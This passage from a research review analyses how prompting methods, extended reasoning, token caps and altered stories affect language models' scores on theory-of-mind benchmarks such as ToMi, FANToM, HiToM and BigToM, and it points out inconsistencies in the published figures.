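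The way the answer was requested and extracted is a more plausible explanation. Wilf and colleagues' printed prompt asks for an option and an answer, and tells the model to always pick an option. Jeon and Lee's ToMi prompt asks for a single word and doesn't tell the model to always pick. A program written to extract one answer format can miss a correct answer in another, and a model may also choose differently when it has to pick an option. On BigToM, where the instructions have the same wording, GPT-3.5-Turbo's chain-of-thought scores are almost identical. This evidence is imperfect, because the smaller Llama-2 model gained 11 points there.

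The published figures also contradict each other. Jeon and Lee report the same true-belief score as Wilf and colleagues, 77.5%, and the same score on questions about the object's location, so a 21-point rise in the false-belief score, on 40% of the questions, should have raised the overall score by 8.5 points. It rose only from 64.1% to 65.2%. If the overall score is right, either the false-belief score was about 37% or the true-belief score was about 59%. In the first case, there is little discrepancy to explain. In the second, the new answer format moved the model's answers away from the object's actual location without making them much more accurate. Several other rows in the same breakdown have this problem, so it isn't possible to tell from the figures which case is correct.

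### PercepToM and UniToMBench

In PercepToM, a method from *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the model lists who perceived each sentence of the story. A program, rather than the model, then removes the sentences that the character being asked about did not perceive, and the model answers from the rest. On ToMi, this raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 78.0% to 100% on false-belief questions and from 73.9% to 82.4% on true-belief questions. Claude 3 Sonnet also improved on both, but Llama 3 70B's false-belief score fell from 80.3% to 74.4%.

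Jung and colleagues then gave the models correct lists of who perceived what, so the models didn't have to work this out. The lists helped little when the whole story was still in the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's false-belief score on ToMi was 72.3%, lower than its score without the lists. The score was 99.3% when a program used the same lists to remove the parts of the story the character had missed. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble ignoring irrelevant information.

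Jeon and Lee's results suggest that the form of the information matters too. They used the same annotations to put "Liam does not know that" before each event Liam missed, and left the events in the story. False-belief scores rose substantially and true-belief scores did not fall. The models seem to make better use of a direct statement that a character doesn't know something than of a list of witnesses that omits the character.

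Removing events can also lower scores. With correct lists and the whole story, GPT-4o scored 86.3% on false-belief questions and 85.4% on true-belief questions. Removing the events that the character had missed raised its false-belief score to 99.3% but lowered its true-belief score to 66.0%, so its average fell slightly.

With SimToM, GPT-4o scored 45.0% on ToMi's false-belief questions in Jung and colleagues' paper and 88.1% in Jeon and Lee's. The samples differed, and the answer formats probably did too. The ToMi prompts that Jung and colleagues print call for an open answer, while Jeon and Lee's offer a choice of two containers. If SimToM's filter removes the sentence that says where the object was, a model choosing between two containers can still guess correctly half the time, but a model giving an open answer has no basis for a guess.

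Thiyagarajan, Parimi and colleagues (2025), in *UniToMBench*, tested SimToM prompts on ToMBench's questions and on 1,025 scenarios of their own. On the false-belief task, all five models did worse with SimToM, and GPT-4o fell from 89.5% to 79.5%. They nevertheless report an improved understanding of false beliefs in their conclusion. GPT-4o improved on other tasks, including hints, where it rose from 76.7% to 83.5%, but Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B got worse on every task.

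GPT-4o's results by question type suggest where SimToM lowers scores. On first-order questions about an object's location, which SimToM was designed for, the score rose only from 96% to 97%. On second-order location questions it fell from 88% to 76%, as one might expect from a method that filters for only one character. It also fell on questions about what a container holds. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo are unreliable, because some are far below the 25% chance level that Thiyagarajan and colleagues give. Its score on one task with a plain prompt was 2%, which suggests a problem with how its answers were read.

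### Checking for a habit of answering "does not know"

A prompt that asks what a character doesn't know could make a model say too often that people don't know things. FANToM is a good test of this because its two-option belief questions offer one statement in which the character has the information and another in which they lack it. A model that always chose the second would get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong.

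With PICTURE, GPT-4o gained 39 points on the false-belief questions and lost 9.4 on the true-belief ones. Some of the gain could come from the prompt making the model answer "does not know" more often on both kinds of question. Suppose the model switches a fixed share *h* of its "knows" answers to "does not know" on each kind. If the true-belief score falls from *t*₀ to *t*₁, then *h* = (*t*₀ − *t*₁)/*t*₀. The switching alone would raise a false-belief score of *f*₀ by *h*(1 − *f*₀).

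For GPT-4o, *h* is 9.4/89.0, or about 11%, which would add 5 points to its false-belief score. Better tracking of what characters know is the obvious explanation for the other 34 points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the habit could account for about 17 of the 47 points PICTURE added. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, SimToM raised the false-belief score from 18.4% to 36.5% and lowered the true-belief score from 90.7% to 73.6%. The habit could explain about 15 of the 18 points gained, so there is little sign that the model understood the characters better.

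The mix of questions also favours PICTURE on FANToM. Judging by how the overall scores average out, about 65% of Jeon and Lee's questions tested false beliefs. With GPT-4o, PICTURE beats PercepToM overall, 87.3% to 84.1%, but PercepToM would lead by half a point if false-belief questions made up half the score.

With PICTURE, GPT-4o's scores on ToMi rose on both false-belief and true-belief questions. With SimToM, Llama 3.1's false-belief score on BigToM rose from 58.8% to 73.9%, but its overall score fell from 68.1% to 62.5%. BigToM has equal numbers of both kinds of question, so the true-belief score must have dropped from about 77% to about 51%.

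One of PICTURE's own errors is an example of this habit. Emma and Alexander are in a lounge with some peas in a crate. Alexander moves the peas to the bathtub before Emma leaves. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrongly wrote that Emma did not know about the move because she had already left, and it answered "crate".

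## Comparisons of models with and without extended reasoning

Perspective-taking prompts give a model a plan for its reasoning. Reasoning models have learned to plan their own reasoning, mostly through training on mathematics, code and other problems where a program can check the answer. If that training carries over to stories about people, a reasoning model should score higher than an ordinary one when neither is given a perspective-taking prompt.

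Gong and colleagues compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones on HiToM, ToMATO and ToMBench. Each table cell gives the score without extended reasoning, then the score with it.

| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
| GPT-4o, o4-mini | 60.7%, 54.7% | 82.2%, 79.2% | 79.7%, 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
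| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

The reasoning models scored higher in every pair on ToMBench and lower in every pair on ToMATO. On HiToM they scored higher in two pairs and lower in three. Some of the gaps are tiny. On ToMATO, o3 scored half a point below GPT-4o, which could be chance even with thousands of questions.

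Only the Qwen3 rows compare the same weights with thinking on and off. o3 differs from GPT-4o in much of its training, so a gap between their scores is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning alone. On HiToM, thinking lowered the smaller Qwen3 model's score by almost 8 points and raised the larger one's by more than 9.

The reasoning models' losses on HiToM come from the higher-order questions. On first-order questions, all five reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts, and o3 led GPT-4o by 91.2% to 69.2%. On fourth-order questions, o3 and Qwen3-32B kept a lead, but R1 trailed V3 by 19.6% to 60.8%. V3's results are odd because its score was only slightly lower on fourth-order questions than on first-order ones (65.0%), although the test should get harder with each order.

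With thinking enabled, Qwen3-8B's scores on ToMATO also fell more on the harder questions, by about 9 points on second-order questions and about 2 on first-order ones. On ToMBench, thinking raised the same model's score by 18 points on questions about beliefs and lowered it by 8 on questions about knowledge.

### The "slow thinking collapse"

Gong and colleagues' main explanation is that long reasoning itself causes errors, an effect they call a slow thinking collapse. On HiToM, R1's correct answers were short, while many of its wrong answers were around 8,000 to 10,000 characters long. These long wrong answers became more common as the order of the questions rose. This pattern alone is weak evidence for the explanation, because a hard question can make a model both write more and fail more often.

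They therefore varied the reasoning budget directly. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest effort setting and 69.3% at the highest. The setting made almost no difference on ToMATO or ToMBench. They also stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which raised its HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%. With thinking off, it scored 55.8%, so a moderate amount of reasoning did better than either extreme.

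The best token limit for Qwen3-32B was 2,000 on HiToM and 1,000 on ToMATO, where the limit raised its score from 71.4% to 72.8%, still slightly below its 73.2% with thinking off. Choosing the best of several limits on the same questions used for the reported score inflates that score slightly, though by far less than 22 points.

Since no single limit suited every case, Gong and colleagues built an intervention called Slow-to-Fast. Reasoning models often write "wait" before rechecking a step or changing course. A program counts these, and when the model is about to write its third "wait", it inserts an instruction to settle on an answer. On HiToM, this raised the score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output, from 57.1% to 70.1%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 55.7%, and Qwen3-32B's did not change. On ToMBench, none of the five models gained more than 0.2 points,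 and one lost almost 3.

Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning helps in mathematics but hurts here because a proof has intermediate steps that the model can check, whereas reasoning about minds does not, so extra reasoning adds noise and can overwrite a correct first impression. This explanation fits their results badly. HiToM's stories come from templates and state who was in the room at each move, so its steps are the easiest of the three test sets to check, yet scores collapse most there. Extra reasoning effort did not lower scores on ToMBench, where many questions depend on social judgement.

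They also recommend choosing between thinking and not thinking for each question, because each mode solves some questions that the other misses. Of the 240 fourth-order questions in HiToM, Qwen3-32B got 58 right in both modes, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without. Choosing the better mode for every question would therefore score 61%, compared with 45% for thinking alone. However, any two imperfect sets of answers will differ in this way, including two from the same mode under slightly different prompts. Without a comparison with such same-mode differences, these counts don't show how much a real method of choosing could gain.

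### Answer options

When Gong and colleagues removed HiToM's list of containers and asked for an open answer, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B's score with thinking rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. Qwen3-8B's score without thinking fell from 55.7% to 51.0%, as expected when a model can no longer guess from a list.

The paper's explanation is option matching. When the answer options are shown, the model compares them repeatedly to justify picking one, instead of following the story to its conclusion. The paper prints the model's reasoning for one question, which shows this pattern. When the options are removed, the same model works through the events in order.

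Their second intervention, Think-to-Match, hides the answer options while the model reasons. The options appear when the model finishes reasoning or is about to write its third "wait", and the model then picks the one closest to its conclusion. This improved scores on HiToM, but Think-to-Match also cuts off long reasoning, so the improvement can't be attributed to hiding the options alone. The experiment with open answers is better evidence for the effect of hiding them.

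Think-to-Match did not help on ToMATO or ToMBench. One ToMBench question asks why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children play. Without seeing the options, the model guessed that the smile might signal an agreement to go to the park, which was not an option. When a question is this open, the options show what kind of answer is expected. On HiToM, the story alone determines the answer, so the options add no necessary information.

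### The output cap as an alternative explanation

A limit on output length may be a simpler explanation for part of the collapse. Gong and colleagues state that they limited output to 2,048 tokens for every model whose settings allowed it. English text runs to roughly 4 to 4.5 characters per token, so the cap falls at about 8,000 to 9,000 characters, and R1's errors cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

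If the cap applied to R1's reasoning, a response that reached it would be cut off before giving a final answer and would count as wrong. Responses that would otherwise have run to 12,000 or 30,000 characters would all end at about the same length, so errors would peak at the cap instead of forming the expected long tail.

This is an inference from the published settings. The paper's 5 March 2026 version reports no truncation rate and does not link to any code. The cap may also not have applied to R1's thinking, since some services have limited only the final answer.

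Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, set far higher token limits for reasoning models, up to 10,000, to avoid cutting them short. They report that models almost never failed to give an answer, except when a very wordy model, such as R1, had a very low limit.

The budget experiments fit the same explanation. Stopping Qwen3-8B at 1,500 tokens and making it answer guarantees an answer before the cap. If cut-off responses account for the whole 22.5-point gain, more than 22.5% of the model's normal responses must have hit the cap, because some of the forced answers would be wrong. If half were right, the share would be 45%.

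Slow-to-Fast offers no such guarantee, because a model can reach the token cap without writing "wait" three times. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by less than 8 points. Qwen3-32B did best on HiToM with a limit of 2,000 tokens, only 48 below the cap. At that limit, the model thinks for nearly as long as in a normal run, and the main difference is that it must answer.

The table sets out how far the cap could explain each finding.

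| Finding | Could cut-off responses explain it? |
|---|---|
| R1's errors on HiToM peak at one length | Yes |
| R1 does worse as the order rises | Yes, if higher orders need longer reasoning |
| o3 does worse on HiToM at high effort | Yes, if the cap applied, because OpenAI counts hidden reasoning as output |
| Qwen3-8B does better when made to answer early | Yes |
| R1 does better without answer options | Partly, if it reasons more briefly without them |
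| Reasoning models trail on ToMATO | Perhaps a little, because R1's errors there do not bunch in the same way |
| Qwen3-8B without thinking does worse without options | No |
| Chain of thought helps non-reasoning models | No |
| Finished reasoning contains mistakes | No |

The last row matters because Gong and colleagues read wrong answers by hand and found real reasoning errors. Some responses updated a character's belief after the character had left the room. Others answered from the wrong character's point of view or treated a character's claim as fact. Cutting responses off could inflate the number of failures, but it could not cause these errors.

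It is also plausible that longer reasoning can hurt accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* describes tasks, built to show this effect, on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. The slow thinking collapse may therefore be real, but its size on HiToM is uncertain until someone repeats the experiment with a larger cap on response length and counts the responses that reach it.

The paper's baselines also vary between experiments. In the main comparison, V3 scored 69.4% on HiToM and Qwen3-32B without thinking scored 58.6%, but in the chain-of-thought experiment they started at 66.5% and 52.5%. Chain of thought raised these scores to 72.3% and 64.7%, gains of about 6 and 12 points. The gains would be half as large if measured from the scores in the main comparison.

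All of these runs supposedly used temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next token, so random variation should be small and a difference in the prompt is a more likely explanation. One HiToM prompt that Gong and colleagues print includes an instruction to analyse the question step by step before answering. If the non-reasoning models received this prompt in the main comparison, they were also reasoning, but more briefly than the reasoning models.

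### Reasoning budgets as part of the elicitation setting

Reasoning effort can change a reasoning model's score as much as a prompt can. On HiToM, o3's scores at its lowest and highest effort differ by 14.5 points, slightly more than the 14 points between o3 and GPT-4o in the main comparison. A score for o3 with a plain question is therefore incomplete without the effort level.

A description of a setting needs to list the thinking limit and the output cap separately, even when they have the same value. A model that reaches its thinking limit still has to answer, but one that reaches its output cap may give no answer. Neither number measures how much the model reasoned. In one setup, Lupu and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,500 tokens per turn, and it sometimes used only 350.

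Formatting instructions can also affect reasoning models' scores. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models extra formatting instructions on four theory-of-mind test sets and reported that scores were significantly lower without them.

### Thought-tracing

Kim and colleagues' main contribution is thought-tracing, a method that gives an ordinary model a fixed procedure for following one character's mind through a story. The procedure does not use the test question. It draws on Bayesian theory of mind, which treats understanding people as inferring the beliefs and goals that would explain their actions.

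1. The method splits the story into the character's actions and everything else. The model then writes down what the character perceived at each point.
2. The model proposes four hypotheses about what the character is thinking, all with equal weight.
3. At each new step, the model updates every hypothesis in light of what the character has since perceived and done.
4. When the character acts, the model rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, on a scale of six levels from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The ratings become the new weights.
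5. If one or two hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program draws four new ones from the old set in proportion to their weights. Likely hypotheses get copied and unlikely ones tend to disappear. If the four become too similar in wording, the model paraphrases them.
6. The model summarizes the weighted hypotheses for each step, and the program inserts the summaries into the story. The model answers the test question with this annotated story in its prompt.

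In symbols, if *p*(*a* | *hᵢ*) is the rated likelihood of action *a* under hypothesis *hᵢ*, the weight of that hypothesis is

*wᵢ* = *p*(*a* | *hᵢ*) / Σⱼ *p*(*a* | *hⱼ*).

Suppose David is looking for a cup and opens the stove, and there are four hypotheses about where he thinks the cup may be. The model rates his action at 0.9 under the hypothesis that he thinks it may be in the stove, and at 0.1 under each of the other three, in which he thinks it is elsewhere. Dividing each rating by their total gives the first hypothesis a weight of 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 and each of the others about 0.08.

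The usual measure of how many hypotheses still count is 1/Σ*wᵢ*², which is about 1.7 here. The program draws a new set of hypotheses when this value falls below 2, so it would draw one now.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on BigToM, FANToM, ParaphrasedToMi (a reworded version of ToMi), and MMToM-QA, which has questions about the beliefs and goals of a person searching a home for an object. The table gives results for two of these.

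| Model and setting | ParaphrasedToMi, all | False-belief | True-belief | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 59.5% | 38.5% | 80.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 67.0% | 76.0% | 58.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, thought-tracing | 76.0% | 84.5% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o, both | 74.3% | 83.0% | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| o1, low effort | 67.8% | 98.5% | 37.0% | 76.5% |
| o1, high effort | 73.0% | 97.0% | 49.0% | 76.5% |
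| o3-mini, low effort | 64.0% | 62.5% | 65.5% | 55.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 64.0% | 99.5% | 28.5% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3% | 77.0% | 59.5% | 49.0% |

On ParaphrasedToMi, GPT-4o with thought-tracing had the highest overall score of the models compared, but it led o1 at high effort by only 3 points on 600 questions, so the two may be equally good. On full question sets in FANToM, GPT-4o scored 54.7% with both thought-tracing and chain of thought, compared with 37.9% for R1 and at most 1.9% for o3-mini. On MMToM-QA, o1 did better than any model with thought-tracing.

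Thought-tracing also used fewer output tokens. On ParaphrasedToMi, GPT-4o with the method produced far fewer than R1, o3-mini, or o1 at medium or high effort. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o with both methods came close to o3-mini at medium effort (69.0% each), with less than half as many output tokens. These counts exclude input tokens. Thought-tracing resends the story so far to the model at every step, so its total token use may compare less well.

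Kim and colleagues state that thought-tracing improved every model on every test set, but their table shows Llama 3.3 70B falling from 47.0% to 44.0% on MMToM-QA. On the same test set, the printed scores for GPT-4o with chain of thought are 82.3% on belief questions and 56.1% on goal questions, which would average about 69%, not the 56.0% given as the overall score. If the two separate scores are right, adding thought-tracing to chain of thought did not improve GPT-4o's overall score on MMToM-QA.

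Most of the benefit on the ToMi stories comes from writing down what the character perceived. GPT-4o's ParaphrasedToMi score fell by 16.2 points without that step, but by only 4.2 when all hypotheses were given equal weight. That makes sense for stories like Sally's, where the question comes before the character does anything that could reveal what she believes. In MMToM-QA, the person opens one cupboard after another, which gives more evidence for weighting the hypotheses. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score there fell by 9 points with equal weights and by 2 without the perception step.

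On stories like Sally's, thought-tracing works much like PercepToM, except that it adds the character's thoughts to the story instead of deleting events.

An overall score can hide the effect of more reasoning. At high rather than low reasoning effort, o3-mini scored 37 points higher on false-belief questions and 37 points lower on true-belief questions, so its overall score was 64.0% at both settings.

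Kim and colleagues report that true-belief scores get worse as effort increases. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, point out that o1's true-belief score instead rose with effort, from 37.0% to 49.0%, though it stayed below the 50% expected from guessing between two containers. De Haan and colleagues' own small experiments suggest that thinking makes Claude more robust to changes in a story.

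Long reasoning isn't a reliable sign of failure across theory-of-mind tests, even on questions that the models find hard. On ParaphrasedToMi, every reasoning model produced longer responses when it was wrong, and R1 switched between lines of thought an average of 9.7 times in wrong answers and 6.2 times in correct ones. On MMToM-QA, wrong answers were no longer than correct ones, and were sometimes shorter.

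### A test inside a game

Lupu and colleagues made the comparison using a word game, Decrypto, instead of stories. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords. Each turn, Alice gives three hints that should let Bob work out a three-digit code, where each digit stands for a keyword. Eve sees the hints but not the keywords, and tries to guess the code too. All guesses and codes become public after each turn, so Eve gradually learns which hints go with which digit.

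One experiment adapts a test in which a child finds pencils in a sweets box and must say what another child would expect in it. The model plays Eve and guesses the keywords. In separate prompts, it learns the real keywords and must say what it previously thought they were, or what a second Eve who doesn't know them would think they are.

Under the weak scoring rule, any answer other than the real keywords passes. Most models did well, and Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model without extended reasoning, slightly outperformed o1 at high effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Under the strong rule, the answer must match the model's own earlier guess, and no model passed more than 10% of the time. The strong rule may be too strict, since another player with the same hints could reasonably guess different words.

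In the other experiment, the model plays Alice and predicts what Eve will guess. Eve was right on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama predicted that she would be right almost every time. They did so even on the first turn, when Eve has seen no earlier hints and can only guess at random among 24 codes. Reminding the models in the prompt that Eve does not know the keywords did not help.

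Llama nevertheless did worse than the others at predicting Eve's exact guess. A model that always predicted the correct code would be right on about 52% of turns without considering what Eve knows, so a model can gain accuracy by making the mistake the experiment is meant to detect. The share of turns on which a model expects Eve to succeed is therefore a more useful measure than accuracy here.

Lupu and colleagues conclude that newer reasoning models are worse at some theory-of-mind tasks than older models. That conclusion depends largely on one older model, and none of these comparisons uses the same model with thinking on and off. In the game itself, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking was the best model at decoding human players' hints. It won 17% of the replayed games, while the people who originally played them won 40%.

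### Evidence from newer models

Gong and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Lupu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5, from August 2025, already looks different. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), it scored about 80% on false-belief tasks, compared with about 55% for people and about 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons by default. The label "reasoning model" therefore seems to predict little about a model's score, and the experiment doesn't show how either model would do with less thinking.

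The closest controlled evidence on newer models concerns a related ability, working out what a speaker means. Someone who says "some boys play" usually believes that not all of them do, though the sentence would still be true if they did. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (October 2026), Kou, Yang and colleagues asked models whether they would draw that conclusion. They kept each model's weights fixed where possible and changed only the amount of thinking. Their safety cap was 8,192 tokens, four times the cap in Gong and colleagues' setup.

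Thinking made most models more literal. GPT-5 drew the "not all" conclusion 20.6 points less often at its highest effort than at its lowest. The rate fell by 16.7 points for Qwen3.8-27B, though that drop could be chance. It rose by 8.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 21.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet's change reversed direction when the answer format changed. Qwen3-8B improved by 17.5 points on a set of indirect answers whose meaning depends on context. The effect of more thinking on social inference therefore varies, even within one model.

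Kou and colleagues also cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and forced an answer at each one. Many models first accepted the "not all" reading and later dropped it. Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B chose that reading 37 percentage points more often with a budget of 128 tokens and 22 points less often with 1,024 tokens.

Applying the same procedure to HiToM could directly test what causes the slow thinking collapse. If long reasoning leads models to abandon correct early answers, forced answers should be right early on and wrong later. If the output cap causes the collapse, forced answers should stay right, or keep improving, until the response is cut off.

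## Altered stories as a check on the gains

An altered story is a standard test story with one detail changed so that the correct answer changes. In the Sally story, for example, the box could be made of glass. Sally would then see the ball when she came back, so the right answer would be the box. The true-belief control has the same answer, but Sally never leaves in that version, so a model can pass it by checking whether she left the room. That shortcut gives the wrong answer in the altered story, because she does leave.

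Researchers can therefore use altered stories to test why prompting or extra thinking raises scores. If a prompt helps a model work out what Sally knows, scores should rise on both standard and altered stories. If it only makes the model more likely to conclude that absent characters don't know things, scores should rise on the standard stories and fall on the altered ones.

### Ullman's alterations

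The altered-story design comes from Ullman's (2023) *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Michal Kosinski of Stanford University had reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman rewrote two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each.

In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. Asked to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%. Ullman then made the bag transparent and added that you can see inside. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%, even though Sam can now see the popcorn.

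The model did better on an indirect version, in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag and the model must complete "She loves eating". It gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. An earlier version of the paper reported a failure on this sentence too, but Ullman traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which made "chocolate" the more likely word.

In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Each change makes the standard answer wrong, and the table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to that answer after the change.

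| Story | Change | Probability of the standard answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam cannot read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | The containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
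| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply. The comparison holds only if the altered story requires the same ability as the original and nothing more, which is disputed for several of these stories.

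### Chain of thought on altered stories

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues combined altered stories with chain-of-thought prompting in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* (2026). They wrote seven base stories and up to ten altered versions of each, using five types of change from Ullman and five new ones. A template turned every version into 16 questions, for 1,088 in total. Most are controls, such as a question about what the container really holds.

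The study tested six open models from 2023 and 2024. It left out reasoning models because the form of their reasoning could not be controlled. The chain-of-thought prompt had the model write down the character's belief after each sentence of the story, and then answer the question. This is closer to a perspective-taking prompt than to "Let's think step by step".

The table gives average accuracy for the six models on the questions about the character's belief.

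| Change | Example | Plain | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Transparent container* | Esther can see the sweets in the bag | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| Preposition* | The mangos are on the box, not in it | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| Uninformative label* | Charlie cannot read | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| Late label* | Charlie filled the box himself | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| Another character's belief* | The question is about Carl | 71.5% | 77.1% |
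| Automatic change | Green mangos ripen, and Charlie doesn't know that they do | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| Unrelated information | Other objects lie near the bottle | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Past pattern | The bag has always contained sweets | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| Untrustworthy informant | A sister who usually lies names the contents | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Inference from feelings | Esther's parents are sure she will like the gift | 37.6% | 25.5% |

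*Types taken from Ullman.

Chain of thought added 22 points on the unchanged stories, but almost none of that gain carried over to the altered ones. Average accuracy across the ten types of change rose from 47.2% to 48.3%, and on Ullman's five types it fell from 44.9% to 44.5%.

The effect of chain of thought differed sharply between models. Yi-34B rose from 43% to 100% on the unchanged stories but got worse on all five of Ullman's types, where its average fell from 45% to 29%. This is what we would expect if the prompt mainly strengthened a habit of giving the standard answer. Llama 3 70B, which already had a perfect score on the unchanged stories, rose from 45% to 54% on the same five types and did not get worse on any of the ten. Writing out the beliefs therefore seems to have helped the strongest of the six models a little on the altered stories.

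These numbers are rough because each model's score for a type of change is based on at most 14 questions, and on only eight for the unreadable label. Llama 3's 57% on transparent containers has a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 79%, and its gains across all ten types amount to about ten more correct answers. Yi and Vicuna account for 19 of the 22 points gained on the unchanged stories.

Nickel and colleagues call a model robust if it scores above 50%, the chance level, on all ten types, and no model did. They count Llama 3 and DBRX as reaching that level on seven types with chain of thought, but they include types where the score was exactly 50%.

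They suggest that chain of thought sometimes lowers accuracy because early details, such as the fact that a character can't read, have less influence as the reasoning gets longer. The table offers little support for this explanation. They class six of the ten changes as working through background facts of this kind. With chain of thought, accuracy fell on three of the six (the unreadable label, the automatic change and the inference from feelings) and rose on the other three, including a 25-point gain for the untrustworthy informant.

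Some altered stories also change far more than one detail. The base story about Esther has five short sentences about a labelled paper bag. In the version that requires an inference from feelings, she has told her parents which sweets she likes, and she then shakes a gift box and reads a card from them. A low score on this version may reflect the extra steps as much as any weakness in tracking beliefs.

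Nickel and colleagues also checked whether the models' written reasoning supported their answers. They had annotated the character's correct belief after every sentence, so a program could mark each chain of thought as right or wrong. They correlated the correctness of the reasoning with the correctness of the final answer. A coefficient of 1 would mean a model answered correctly exactly when its reasoning was correct, and 0 would mean no connection.

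The coefficients ran from 0.31 for Yi to 0.58 for Llama 3, and four of the six models reached 0.4, the threshold that Nickel and colleagues set for calling a model faithful to its reasoning. They conclude that most wrong answers come from flawed steps, so better reasoning should produce better answers. But a correlation can't establish this, because an easy story makes both the reasoning and the answer more likely to be right. A stronger test would be to edit one step of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Mixtral is an exception, since chain of thought raised its score even where the reasoning was wrong.

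### Reasoning models on altered stories

De Haan and colleagues ran the comparison that Nickel and colleagues left out. They tested Claude with thinking on and off, along with three models that reason by default: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 at high effort and Grok-3-mini. An answer earned two points if it was correct with sound reasoning, and one if the reasoning came close or the model changed its answer when asked about it.

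Claude's scores on the classic tests had little room to improve. It got full marks on first- and second-order Sally–Anne stories with and without thinking. Its total score was also the same in both modes on the Strange Stories, which cover lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffing. Thinking raised its score from 92% to 100% on the Imposing Memory test, which asks true-or-false questions about a long story with up to five levels of mental states. About two thirds of that difference comes from the third-level questions about mental states, where R1, GPT-5 and Grok-3-mini also lost points. Most of the rest comes from questions that test only factual memory.

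De Haan and colleagues wrote new altered stories based on Ullman's principles, because newer models may have seen the originals in training. The table gives the average score on the two questions about each story.

| Change | Claude, thinking off | Claude, thinking on | R1 | GPT-5 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Driver who cannot read a road sign | 75% | 100% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
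| Trusted friend | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Jake fills and labels the box himself | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Flower moved between transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Flower moved from on top of a chest to on top of a suitcase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Phone call about the move | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All seven | 50% | 71% | 64% | 68% | 64% |

Thinking raised Claude's score on four of the seven alterations and lowered it on none. Nearly every model failed the two flower stories. In one of them, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu should see it there when he returns. Claude's reasoning summary lists these events correctly and includes the fact that Adu doesn't know about the move. It then labels the story a "classic false belief task" and gives the usual answer for that type of story, that Adu will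 look on the chest.

How much thinking helped depends heavily on the scoring. Claude's scores with and without thinking differ on six of the 14 questions, and the non-thinking version got half marks on all six. In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When asked "Why?", it changed its answer to toys, because Jake had put them there himself.

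A thinking model can make the same correction before it answers and get full marks. It also doesn't get the follow-up question, because its reasoning counts as the explanation. The gap between the modes could be as large as six questions out of 14 if only first answers counted, and could disappear if only final answers did.

### More robust, or newly able?

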